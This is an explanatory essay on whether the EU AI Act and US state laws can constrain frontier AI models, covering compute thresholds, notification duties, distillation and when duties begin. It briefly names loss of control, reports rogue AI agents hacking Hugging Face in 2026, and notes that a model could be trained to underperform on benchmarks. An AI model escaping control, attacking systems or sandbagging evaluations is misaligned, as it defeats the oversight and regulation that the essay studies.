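# Whether AI Regulation Can Constrain the Development of General-Purpose Models with Dangerous Capabilities

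## What a legal limit on AI development is

A legal limit on AI development is a law that makes a company stop, delay or change the training or release of an AI model. Most technology law deals with products already on sale, but these limits can apply while a model is still being developed. Supporters of such limits fear that the most capable models could help people build weapons or break into computer systems on a large scale, or could escape their operators' control. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has had the power to enforce the part of its general AI law, the AI Act, that covers the companies behind such models.

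In the European Commission's *Article 3* text, the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 all count, as Marcelin notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service. A program that only reads chest X-rays would not count, because it performs only one kind of task. The Act has separate rules for models and for systems, which are the products people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters and web access.

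### From training run to retirement

A developer makes a model in stages, and a law can apply to any of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the usual order. The developer first collects and cleans data, much of it from the internet. In the large pre-training run that follows, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute.

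Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is unrefined. Developers then make it more useful by training it on worked examples from a particular field, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, which is called reinforcement learning. They alternate this training with testing until they are satisfied with the results. They test for usefulness and for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model can give a novice real help with a pathogen.

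A developer can use a model internally, to write code or do research, before releasing it to customers. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about models at this stage. When the developer releases a closed model, it keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access, so it can watch for abuse, change the model or withdraw it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them afterward. Developers continue to update models after release, often by training the same base model further. They can retire a closed model by shutting off access, but copies of an open-weight model stay on other people's machines.

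The pre-training run is the easiest of these stages for a government to notice, because it needs so many chips and so much money, but it is becoming a less complete guide to what a model can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from further training and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A developer can therefore finish a run, pass every check, and make the same model considerably more capable some months later. Under guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, a model's life begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" and includes the same provider's later work on the model, according to the trade news site PPC Land, which quotes them.

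In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the outputs of a strong "teacher" model. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward, because somebody must build the teacher first, but it spreads abilities quickly and cheaply. It also works on closed models, since the student needs only the teacher's outputs and not its weights. A limit on expensive training runs therefore does little to stop developers from cheaply imitating a model that already exists.

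### The dangers that lawmakers have in mind

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause harm on a large scale. The EU's lawmakers list their concerns in the preamble to the AI Act, in *Recital 110* (European Commission). Models might make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop. They might also find and exploit weaknesses in software, interfere with critical infrastructure, copy themselves, or train other models. The list also includes disinformation and discrimination, which depend less on a model being the most capable of its day.

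The Act uses "systemic risk" as an umbrella term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues use the same term differently, for the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and people's autonomy. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that sets out one way to comply with the Act, narrows the Act's list of dangers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a provider following the Code must always assess four risks: the four classes of weapon just mentioned, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

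The strength of the evidence varies considerably by risk. For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations. The evidence for biological weapons is less direct. Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits attackers. On loss of control, they concluded that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause it. However, their evidence stops before December 2025, so it predates the incidents of 2026, including the hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission has been gathering information about the hack.

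These dangers have two sources, which Recital 110 lists as "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Misuse means that a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. Misalignment means that the model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, which can arise even if no user has bad motives.

A law that applies only when a model is released would address much of the risk from misuse but miss much of the risk from misalignment. Most of the misuse risk begins when outsiders get access, and a developer can reduce it by training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how customers use it and closing accounts. Misalignment can do damage while the model is still in testing or internal use. There are exceptions to this division. If someone steals the weights, misuse can begin before release, and misalignment may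 still cause harm after release if an agent carries out an honest customer's ordinary instruction in a way that nobody wanted.

### Five kinds of rule

We can compare very different laws by asking whether each would make a developer halt a training run, or hold back a release, that it would otherwise have gone ahead with. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards after their own testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards may well have been worth having, but the developers chose them voluntarily and still released the models, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a law could have stopped the releases.

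The test is hard to apply from outside a company. A company may pause a model for its own reasons when a law would also have required it to, or it may drop a model that nobody ever hears about because its lawyers read the law. A law that passes the test may still be a bad one, since the model it stops might have been harmless. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

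The mildest kind of rule requires a developer to disclose something to the public or a regulator, then lets it continue. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model (the company that places it on the EU market) to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training content. A provider that published an alarming summary would have complied in full. Disclosure can lead to a halt only if customers, journalists or officials react to what they learn.

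A duty to manage risk requires more of a company, which must look for dangers and reduce them. This is the core of what the Act requires for the most capable general-purpose models. As CSET describes the process under the Code, the provider identifies possible systemic risks, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process until every risk is at an acceptable level. In principle this can block a release, because a provider whose safeguards are never sufficient can never complete the process. In practice, whether it does depends almost entirely on what counts as "acceptable" and whether anyone can overrule the provider's judgment.

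Under prior approval, a model cannot be released until a public authority, or a body it has appointed, approves it, whereas under a duty to manage risk the release goes ahead unless a regulator intervenes. The Act uses something close to prior approval for certain "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes some software for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. According to Marcelin, national authorities designate independent bodies to assess such systems before they enter the EU market. General-purpose models face no equivalent step. Prior approval lets an authority stop a dangerous model before it is in use, but it also delays safe models, and it is only meaningful if the authority's staff understand what they are approving.

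A cap or ban prohibits some things no matter how careful the developer is. The Act bans nine practices, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. All nine concern what people do with AI and what particular systems are for, not how capable a model may become. The newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that added this ban, states that the ban should not prevent providers "from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images and video. A cap on development itself might instead forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute, or limit how fast capabilities may grow from one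 model to the next.

Liability after harm does not fit on this scale because it requires nothing in advance. If a model injures someone, a court can order the developer to pay. The hope is that a developer who expects to pay will take more care, and may hold back a model it cannot make safe. Regulators do not have to work out beforehand which safeguards are right, which is an advantage when the technology changes this quickly.

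Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and releasing a model carries a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50 million. If the release would earn $200 million, liability alone gives the developer no financial reason to stop, even though the expected harm to everyone else is five times the gain. Economists who study law call this the judgment-proof problem. Liability also depends on victims being able to trace the damage to one model, which may be hard after a cyberattack or the release of a pathogen.

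### The AI Act in outline

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the EU's AI Act in 2024. Much of its vocabulary comes from product-safety law. Article 3, for example, defines withdrawal, recall and the CE marking, the label with which a provider indicates that an AI system meets the EU's requirements. Most duties in product-safety law depend on the moment when a product, such as a toy or a lift, is sold. The Act's equivalent is "placing on the market", the first time a company makes a model available in the EU in the course of business. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that moment. This exclusion is in tension with the Commission's view that a model's life begins with the pre-training run.

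The Act's duties take effect in stages. The dates below come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and, for models already on sale, the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
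| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys |

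The last two dates are later than the original ones because the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, though much of the press coverage treated it as a delay of the whole Act. The Commission's powers over providers of these models began on schedule. For the year before that, providers had legal duties, but the Commission could not fine them for breaking them.

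The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is the one body responsible for general-purpose models. Under Article 3, any mention of the AI Office in the Act means the Commission itself. According to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its powers range from requesting information to imposing fines and requesting that a model be withdrawn from the market. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and, according to the law firm CMS, can alert it to possible systemic risks.

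Each member state must name at least one authority to oversee the bodies that assess high-risk systems and at least one to check AI systems already on the market. Some states have been slow to do so. Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 states. These authorities police most AI systems but not general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office instead oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a company's chatbot that runs on the company's own model.

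The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some states have passed their own laws, and the federal government has acted through executive measures, including export controls.

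## Choosing which models the law covers

Companies, universities and hobbyists train thousands of AI models, very few of which could do large-scale harm. A law has to identify those few early enough to be effective, but nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. The AI Act therefore starts with the number of operations a developer plans to use for training, which the developer knows in advance. It also lets the Commission add models that this measure leaves out.

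### How the AI Act sorts models

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on "significant generality", which a small company cannot easily check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore normally classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission had proposed a lower figure, but raised it because academic and non-profit groups had built the smaller models among its reference examples only for research.

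The compute threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because its task is too narrow. An unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify as general-purpose.

The heavier duties, to assess and reduce large-scale risks, apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

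The European Commission's *Article 52* text requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the first condition or it learns that the model will. The notice must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. The provider can also argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission advises including benchmark scores or forecasts of them, along with details of the model's design and data. Safeguards do not support this argument because, in the Commission's view, a model that is safe only because its provider has restrained it still poses the risk. The provider should instead report them as part of its compliance.

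A provider that contests its model's systemic-risk classification must keep meeting its duties while the Commission considers its argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the systemic-risk duties end from that moment, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject it, the provider can see a draft decision and respond before the decision is final.

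The rebuttal may become more important than the drafters expected. "High-impact" is a relative standard that rises as the best models improve, and the Commission accepts in its guidelines that it refers to no fixed level. The 10^25 threshold, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it. Over time, more models will exceed it without being anywhere near the most advanced, and successful rebuttals, which the Act allows only "exceptionally", will become less unusual.

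The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's parameters, data, compute, and types of input and output. They also include its benchmark performance, how autonomously it acts, and how many people and businesses use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of all models with systemic risk.

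### Counting the operations

The Commission accepts two methods of estimating training compute. The first uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak they achieve.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and uses them at 40% of that peak. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. They reach 10^25 operations after 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, and 10^26 after about 29 days.

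The second method uses the model's design. For a typical large language model, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 400 billion parameters would cross 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends that providers report both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false report.

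These calculations determine when a developer has to notify the Commission. A company that books the example cluster for three months plans to use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the threshold, so it cannot plausibly claim that it did not expect to cross the threshold on day three. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run starts and to notify based on that estimate. Providers have two weeks to notify from the moment they know they will reach the threshold. Even so, a company that settled its plans on the day it started training and took the full two weeks to notify would have used almost 5 × 10^25 FLOP before its notice arrived.

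Erben and colleagues would ask for the first notice earlier, when the developer allocates chips for training, typically three to four weeks before it starts. A fuller report would follow after training, and another once the model is final. They concede that a regulator would learn little about risk from the first notice, since there is no model to examine yet. It would mainly give the regulator time to prepare. Under the current Act, a provider that has sent its notice does not have to wait for a reply before starting or continuing training.

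Whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold depends partly on which compute the developer has to count. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of private synthetic data (training material produced by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments, exploratory research and the training of auxiliary models that score the model's outputs. If it makes a model by distillation, it can also leave out the compute that went into the "teacher" model.

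The Commission allows a 30% margin of error in compute estimates. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The margin hardly matters for the largest models, whose compute is many times the threshold, but it could matter for those clustered around it.

### When somebody else changes the model

Companies often take an existing model and train it further. If every such company became a provider, thousands of small firms would have to document models that they had barely changed. The European Commission therefore treats a modifier as a provider only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it,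 it instead uses a third of the legal threshold, which is 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other.

The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, points out that the rule does not apply to the original developer. The developer's later work on its own model adds to the same total.

Under the rule of thumb, anyone who modifies a model with systemic risk using more than a third of the original's training compute takes on the full systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. That limit is very high for the largest models. xAI's Grok 4 took approximately 5 × 10^26 to train, so the limit for modifying it is about 1.7 × 10^26. A company could use ten times the Act's own systemic-risk threshold to change a model of that size and still be below the limit. If the company could not find out the original's compute, its limit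 would be 3.3 × 10^24, about a fiftieth as much. A modifier is therefore held to a stricter standard when the original developer keeps its figures secret, which is hard to justify by the risk of the modification.

Harmful changes may also need very little compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. If a model's weights are available, that could be enough to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its compute criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It could still act against a dangerous modification that used little compute, because its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

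*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, another study for the Commission, considers the alternative of measuring differences in a model's capabilities, or in its individual answers, before and after the modification. These differences are closer to what the law is meant to address, but a small firm would have to run tests to measure them, whereas it can find its compute use on a bill.

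### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, in a list that runs to mid-2025. It could not rule out that another 22 also reached that level. The figures are rough because many developers no longer publish their compute. When Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates at or below 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the true number could easily differ by several models.

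Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have training compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. In the summary of its findings, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest training run and estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

At that rate, the number of models above the thresholds would grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on AI investment, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Both projections are based on trends up to early 2025, and most of the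 companies' training runs since then are unknown to the public.

Erben and colleagues think that the current threshold catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They suggest raising it to 10^26 and using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number that a regulator could examine properly. If Epoch AI's central projection is right, however, 10^26 will cover more models than that by early 2027. Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold that moves automatically, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, this would be 5 × 10^25, and six of the models on Epoch AI's list have estimates at or above it. Eight others on the list have no numerical estimate.

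Whether a moving threshold is a good idea depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to give a regulator an early look at the newest models should rise with the frontier. One meant to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon should fall over time, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. A model that was dangerous in 2025 does not become safe because a larger one appears in 2026, although defences may improve in the meantime. Erben and colleagues raise this question and leave it to policymakers. The Act also leaves it open, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models but justifies the category by the harm its models might do.

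### Where compute misleads

Supporters of compute thresholds have a good practical case. Erben and colleagues note that compute correlates with capability, that developers can estimate it before training, and that outsiders such as cloud companies could help check it. Compute also correlates with cost, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year. The projections above suggest that runs above any fixed threshold will not stay this rare for long.

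The correlation between compute and capability has been weakening, partly because algorithms have improved. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements that its competitors had found. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted.

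The EU's count of training compute includes reinforcement learning after pre-training. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that teaching a model to reason at length can take very little extra compute for the improvement it brings, so a model can become much more capable while its total barely rises. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. It made R1 by further training its earlier V3 model, and no DeepSeek model is among the 33 on Epoch AI's list.

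A developer can also spend compute on inference, when the model answers, by having it write out long chains of reasoning or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them count training compute and none imposes any duty related to inference. It gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could work on the answer for longer. The training compute would then be a tenth of the Act's threshold instead of ten times it.

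*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes adding the logarithm of training compute to the logarithm of inference compute, with a weight on each. If the weights were equal, a hundredfold increase in inference would count as much as a hundredfold increase in training. This would be difficult to apply because a model's training compute is fixed, while its inference compute is chosen each time someone uses it. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the default setting, the most the developer sells, or the most a determined user could arrange. With open-weight models, the only upper limit is the user's budget.

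Distillation creates the largest gap in coverage because the Commission lets developers leave out the teacher's compute. A student that took 10^24 FLOP to train falls below the 10^25 threshold even if its teacher took 5 × 10^26. This might matter for small models from leading developers. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, which OpenAI sold as capable reasoning models, are probably below 10^25. But if a student inherited its teacher's total, every small model trained on a few thousand of a large model's outputs would face the same duties as the large model. The regulator could instead count the teacher's compute only when the student comes close to matching the teacher, but it would then need a way to measure capability.

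### Other ways to draw the line

Measuring capability directly would avoid all of these problems. One study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* shows how this might work. A regulator picks several broad benchmarks, such as tests of programming, mathematics and graduate-level science. A statistical method called principal component analysis then weights the scores to best capture the differences between models. The regulator chooses a reference model, and any model with a higher combined score counts as having high-impact capabilities.

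Defining covered models by their test scores would include an efficient model like R1 however little compute went into it. But the tests measure general ability, which is only loosely related to danger, and models improve so fast that a fixed set of tests soon can't distinguish the best ones. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation might also train a model to do badly on them. The most basic limitation is that a model can't be scored before it is trained, so a law that relies on measured capability alone can restrain a release but cannot apply to a training run that has not begun.

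California and New York combine a compute threshold with a test of company size. California's SB 53 of 2025 covers "frontier models" that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties, mainly publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to replace the spending test with California's revenue test.

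| Law | Compute threshold | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, open to rebuttal, with designation below it | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |

A company-based trigger works well when it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Once a company is covered, the law can apply to everything it does, including distilled models, reinforcement learning and models it uses only internally. The company cannot avoid the law by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. A revenue threshold is also easy to audit. Universities and most start-ups are not covered, so regulators can demand more of the companies that remain.

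The main weakness of a revenue test is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything, and a revenue test would miss it. A spending test would cover that laboratory. In the earlier example, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so New York's original thresholds of $100 million and 10^26 operations were aimed at companies of much the same size. Another advantage of a spending test is that, as chips become cheaper, the compute needed to reach the threshold rises without any change in the law. As with any rising threshold, however, the law will gradually stop covering older capabilities that remain dangerous.

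The bluntest approach is for a regulator to name the developers it covers. The European Commission already does this in competition law when it designates large online platforms as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. Naming developers makes it clear who is covered, and a company cannot avoid the rules by adjusting a single number. But the regulator can only name developers it has heard of, and each decision invites lobbying or a lawsuit. Designation under Annex XIII of the AI Act is similar but narrower, because the Commission names individual models.

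CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects more generally that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart significantly from the AI Act's original approach. The Act began as a "technologically neutral" law, meaning that it regulated systems by their use and not by how they were built. Lawmakers added the thresholds when large models such as those behind ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. The objection has force where the danger lies in a particular use, such as screening job applicants, but less for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot list the uses in advance.

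### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only determines which models a regulator looks at first, and that tests, rebuttals and designation can correct the mistakes. Erben and colleagues write that the threshold "does not need to be perfect" because the Commission can also classify models below it. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, similarly calls 10^25 an initial threshold that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

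The reply works well for models that the filter catches by mistake, because their providers have some extra paperwork but can argue that the law shouldn't cover them. It also worked well for the leading models in mid-2025. Those from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were all probably above 10^25 FLOP, so any filter set near that level would have caught them.

The AI Act corrects its compute threshold much less well when the threshold misses a model than when it wrongly catches one. Article 52 requires the provider of any model with high-impact capabilities to notify the Commission, whatever the model's compute. However, the Commission's guidelines say that, until it adopts further rules, a provider has this duty only if a model crosses the compute threshold or if the provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The provider of an efficient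 model trained with 5 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the threshold, therefore has no clear duty to notify. The Commission has to discover the model itself or rely on the Scientific Panel, and the systemic-risk duties begin only when it informs the provider of its decision to designate the model. By then the model may have been on the market for months. If its weights are open, designation can impose duties on the provider but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

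The Commission has had the power to add benchmarks from the start. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an MLex report on an internal note, the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave the systemic-risk criteria lower priority. As of 27 July 2026, the official text still gave 10^25 floating-point operations as the only numerical threshold. Raising it without adding benchmarks would reduce the Commission's workload but leave more models that could be dangerous below the threshold.

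A second, much lighter filter could close the gap. Every provider of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP could send the AI Office the model's scores on a short set of tests, unless the model is already covered. The office could then look more closely at any model that performs unusually well for its compute. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, which is too many for full risk assessments but few enough for the office to review a page of results from each. Providers could send false scores, but the office could rerun the tests on any model the public can use.

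## Deciding whether duties begin at training, internal use or release

A law that covers the right models can still apply too late, because a misaligned model can do damage inside the company before its release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

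A lawmaker can start a developer's duties when training begins, when the developer first uses the model internally, or when it releases the model. The AI Act contains wording that supports each of these options, and lawyers disagree about which wording prevails.

### The wording of the Act

Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. For AI systems, it also covers providers that put a system into service, which Article 3 defines as supplying it for first use, either to a customer or for the provider's "own use in the Union". Article 2 does not mention providers that put a *model* into service, and much of the dispute comes from this omission.

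Two exclusions then narrow the scope. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models and systems before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Other EU law still applies to this work, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3 defines as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A hospital's trial of diagnostic software on real patients would be an example. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", such as a university model built only to study how language models store facts.

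Article 2(8) exempts the developer's work. The research and prototyping exception in Article 3(63), the definition of a general-purpose model, goes further by taking the model itself out of the legal category. While that exception applies, the duties for general-purpose models cannot apply to the developer's model.

The preamble is harder to reconcile. Recital 97, which explains the scope of the model rules, makes four points:

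- The duties apply once a provider has placed a model on the market.
- A provider that builds its own model into its own system, and then sells that system or puts it into service, has placed the model on the market.
- The duties do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.
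- Models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, because of the harm they might do.

A recital has less legal force than an article. The EU's Court of Justice accepts that a recital may "cast light" on how to interpret a rule, as Pistillo notes, but a recital cannot override the rule.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins at the earliest of the three moments, with the large pre-training run. Smaller experimental runs before it don't count. Providers of systemic-risk models should assess and reduce risks continuously throughout that life, with more thorough checks before key decisions. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

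### The argument that duties wait for release

Under one reading of the model rules, the release reading, a developer owes nothing until it places the model on the market. The argument starts from Article 3, which defines a provider of a model as someone who develops it *and* places it on the market. Every duty in the model rules falls on providers, and a company that trains a model and keeps it is not that model's provider.

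Article 2 applies "putting into service" to systems but omits it for models in the same sentence, so a court would probably assume the omission was deliberate. Even if a court stretched the word "provider" to cover a company that only uses its model internally, Article 3(63) would exclude a research model from the category of general-purpose models, and Article 2(8) would exempt the company's tests. The first point of recital 97 confirms the conclusion.

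The main strength of this reading is that almost all of it rests on the binding articles. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, similarly argues that internal research models and pre-market testing are generally outside the AI Act, so incidents in controlled test environments may go unregulated. In his view, the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to reduce certain systemic risks, offers little help because an internal model is not part of the service it regulates.

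Other lawyers are less definite. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), a report for the policy site Tech Policy Press, Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel calls the AI Act "product legislation" and says experts have not yet agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. According to the law firm Weil's guide *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the Act generally does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, unless a product or service depends on it or its use affects people's rights.

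The Act's notification rule is hard to explain if duties begin only at release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* cross the compute threshold, so the notice can fall due before training ends. Under Recital 114, providers of systemic-risk models should also take measures along "the entire model's lifecycle".

A defender can reply that these rules concern models on their way to the market. A developer that intends to release a model must notify and prepare, and after the release the Commission can ask what it did during training. This reading makes the text consistent, but it also makes the duties depend on the developer's plans. A company that had not yet decided whether to release its model would have no duties, even if its training run were identical to that of a company planning a release. A developer that could not show its best model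 to be safe would even have a reason to keep it in the company, where it could use the model to speed up its own research without the duties that come with release.

### The argument that internal use is enough

Pistillo examines several routes by which internal use could trigger the Act. The most persuasive gets around the omission in Article 2 by starting from systems:

1. Developers rarely use a bare model. To be useful to staff, a model needs software that gives it tools, access to files and permission to run code. The model and this software together form an AI system.
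2. Article 2 covers a provider that puts a system into service, and this includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU.
3. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market.
4. The developer is therefore the provider of a model on the market and owes the duties for it, including the systemic-risk duties if the model is capable enough.

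On this argument, the drafters may have left out any mention of putting models into service because a model that reaches service inside a system already counts as placed on the market. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would strangely apply to an internal tool built on a weak, narrow model but not to one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model.

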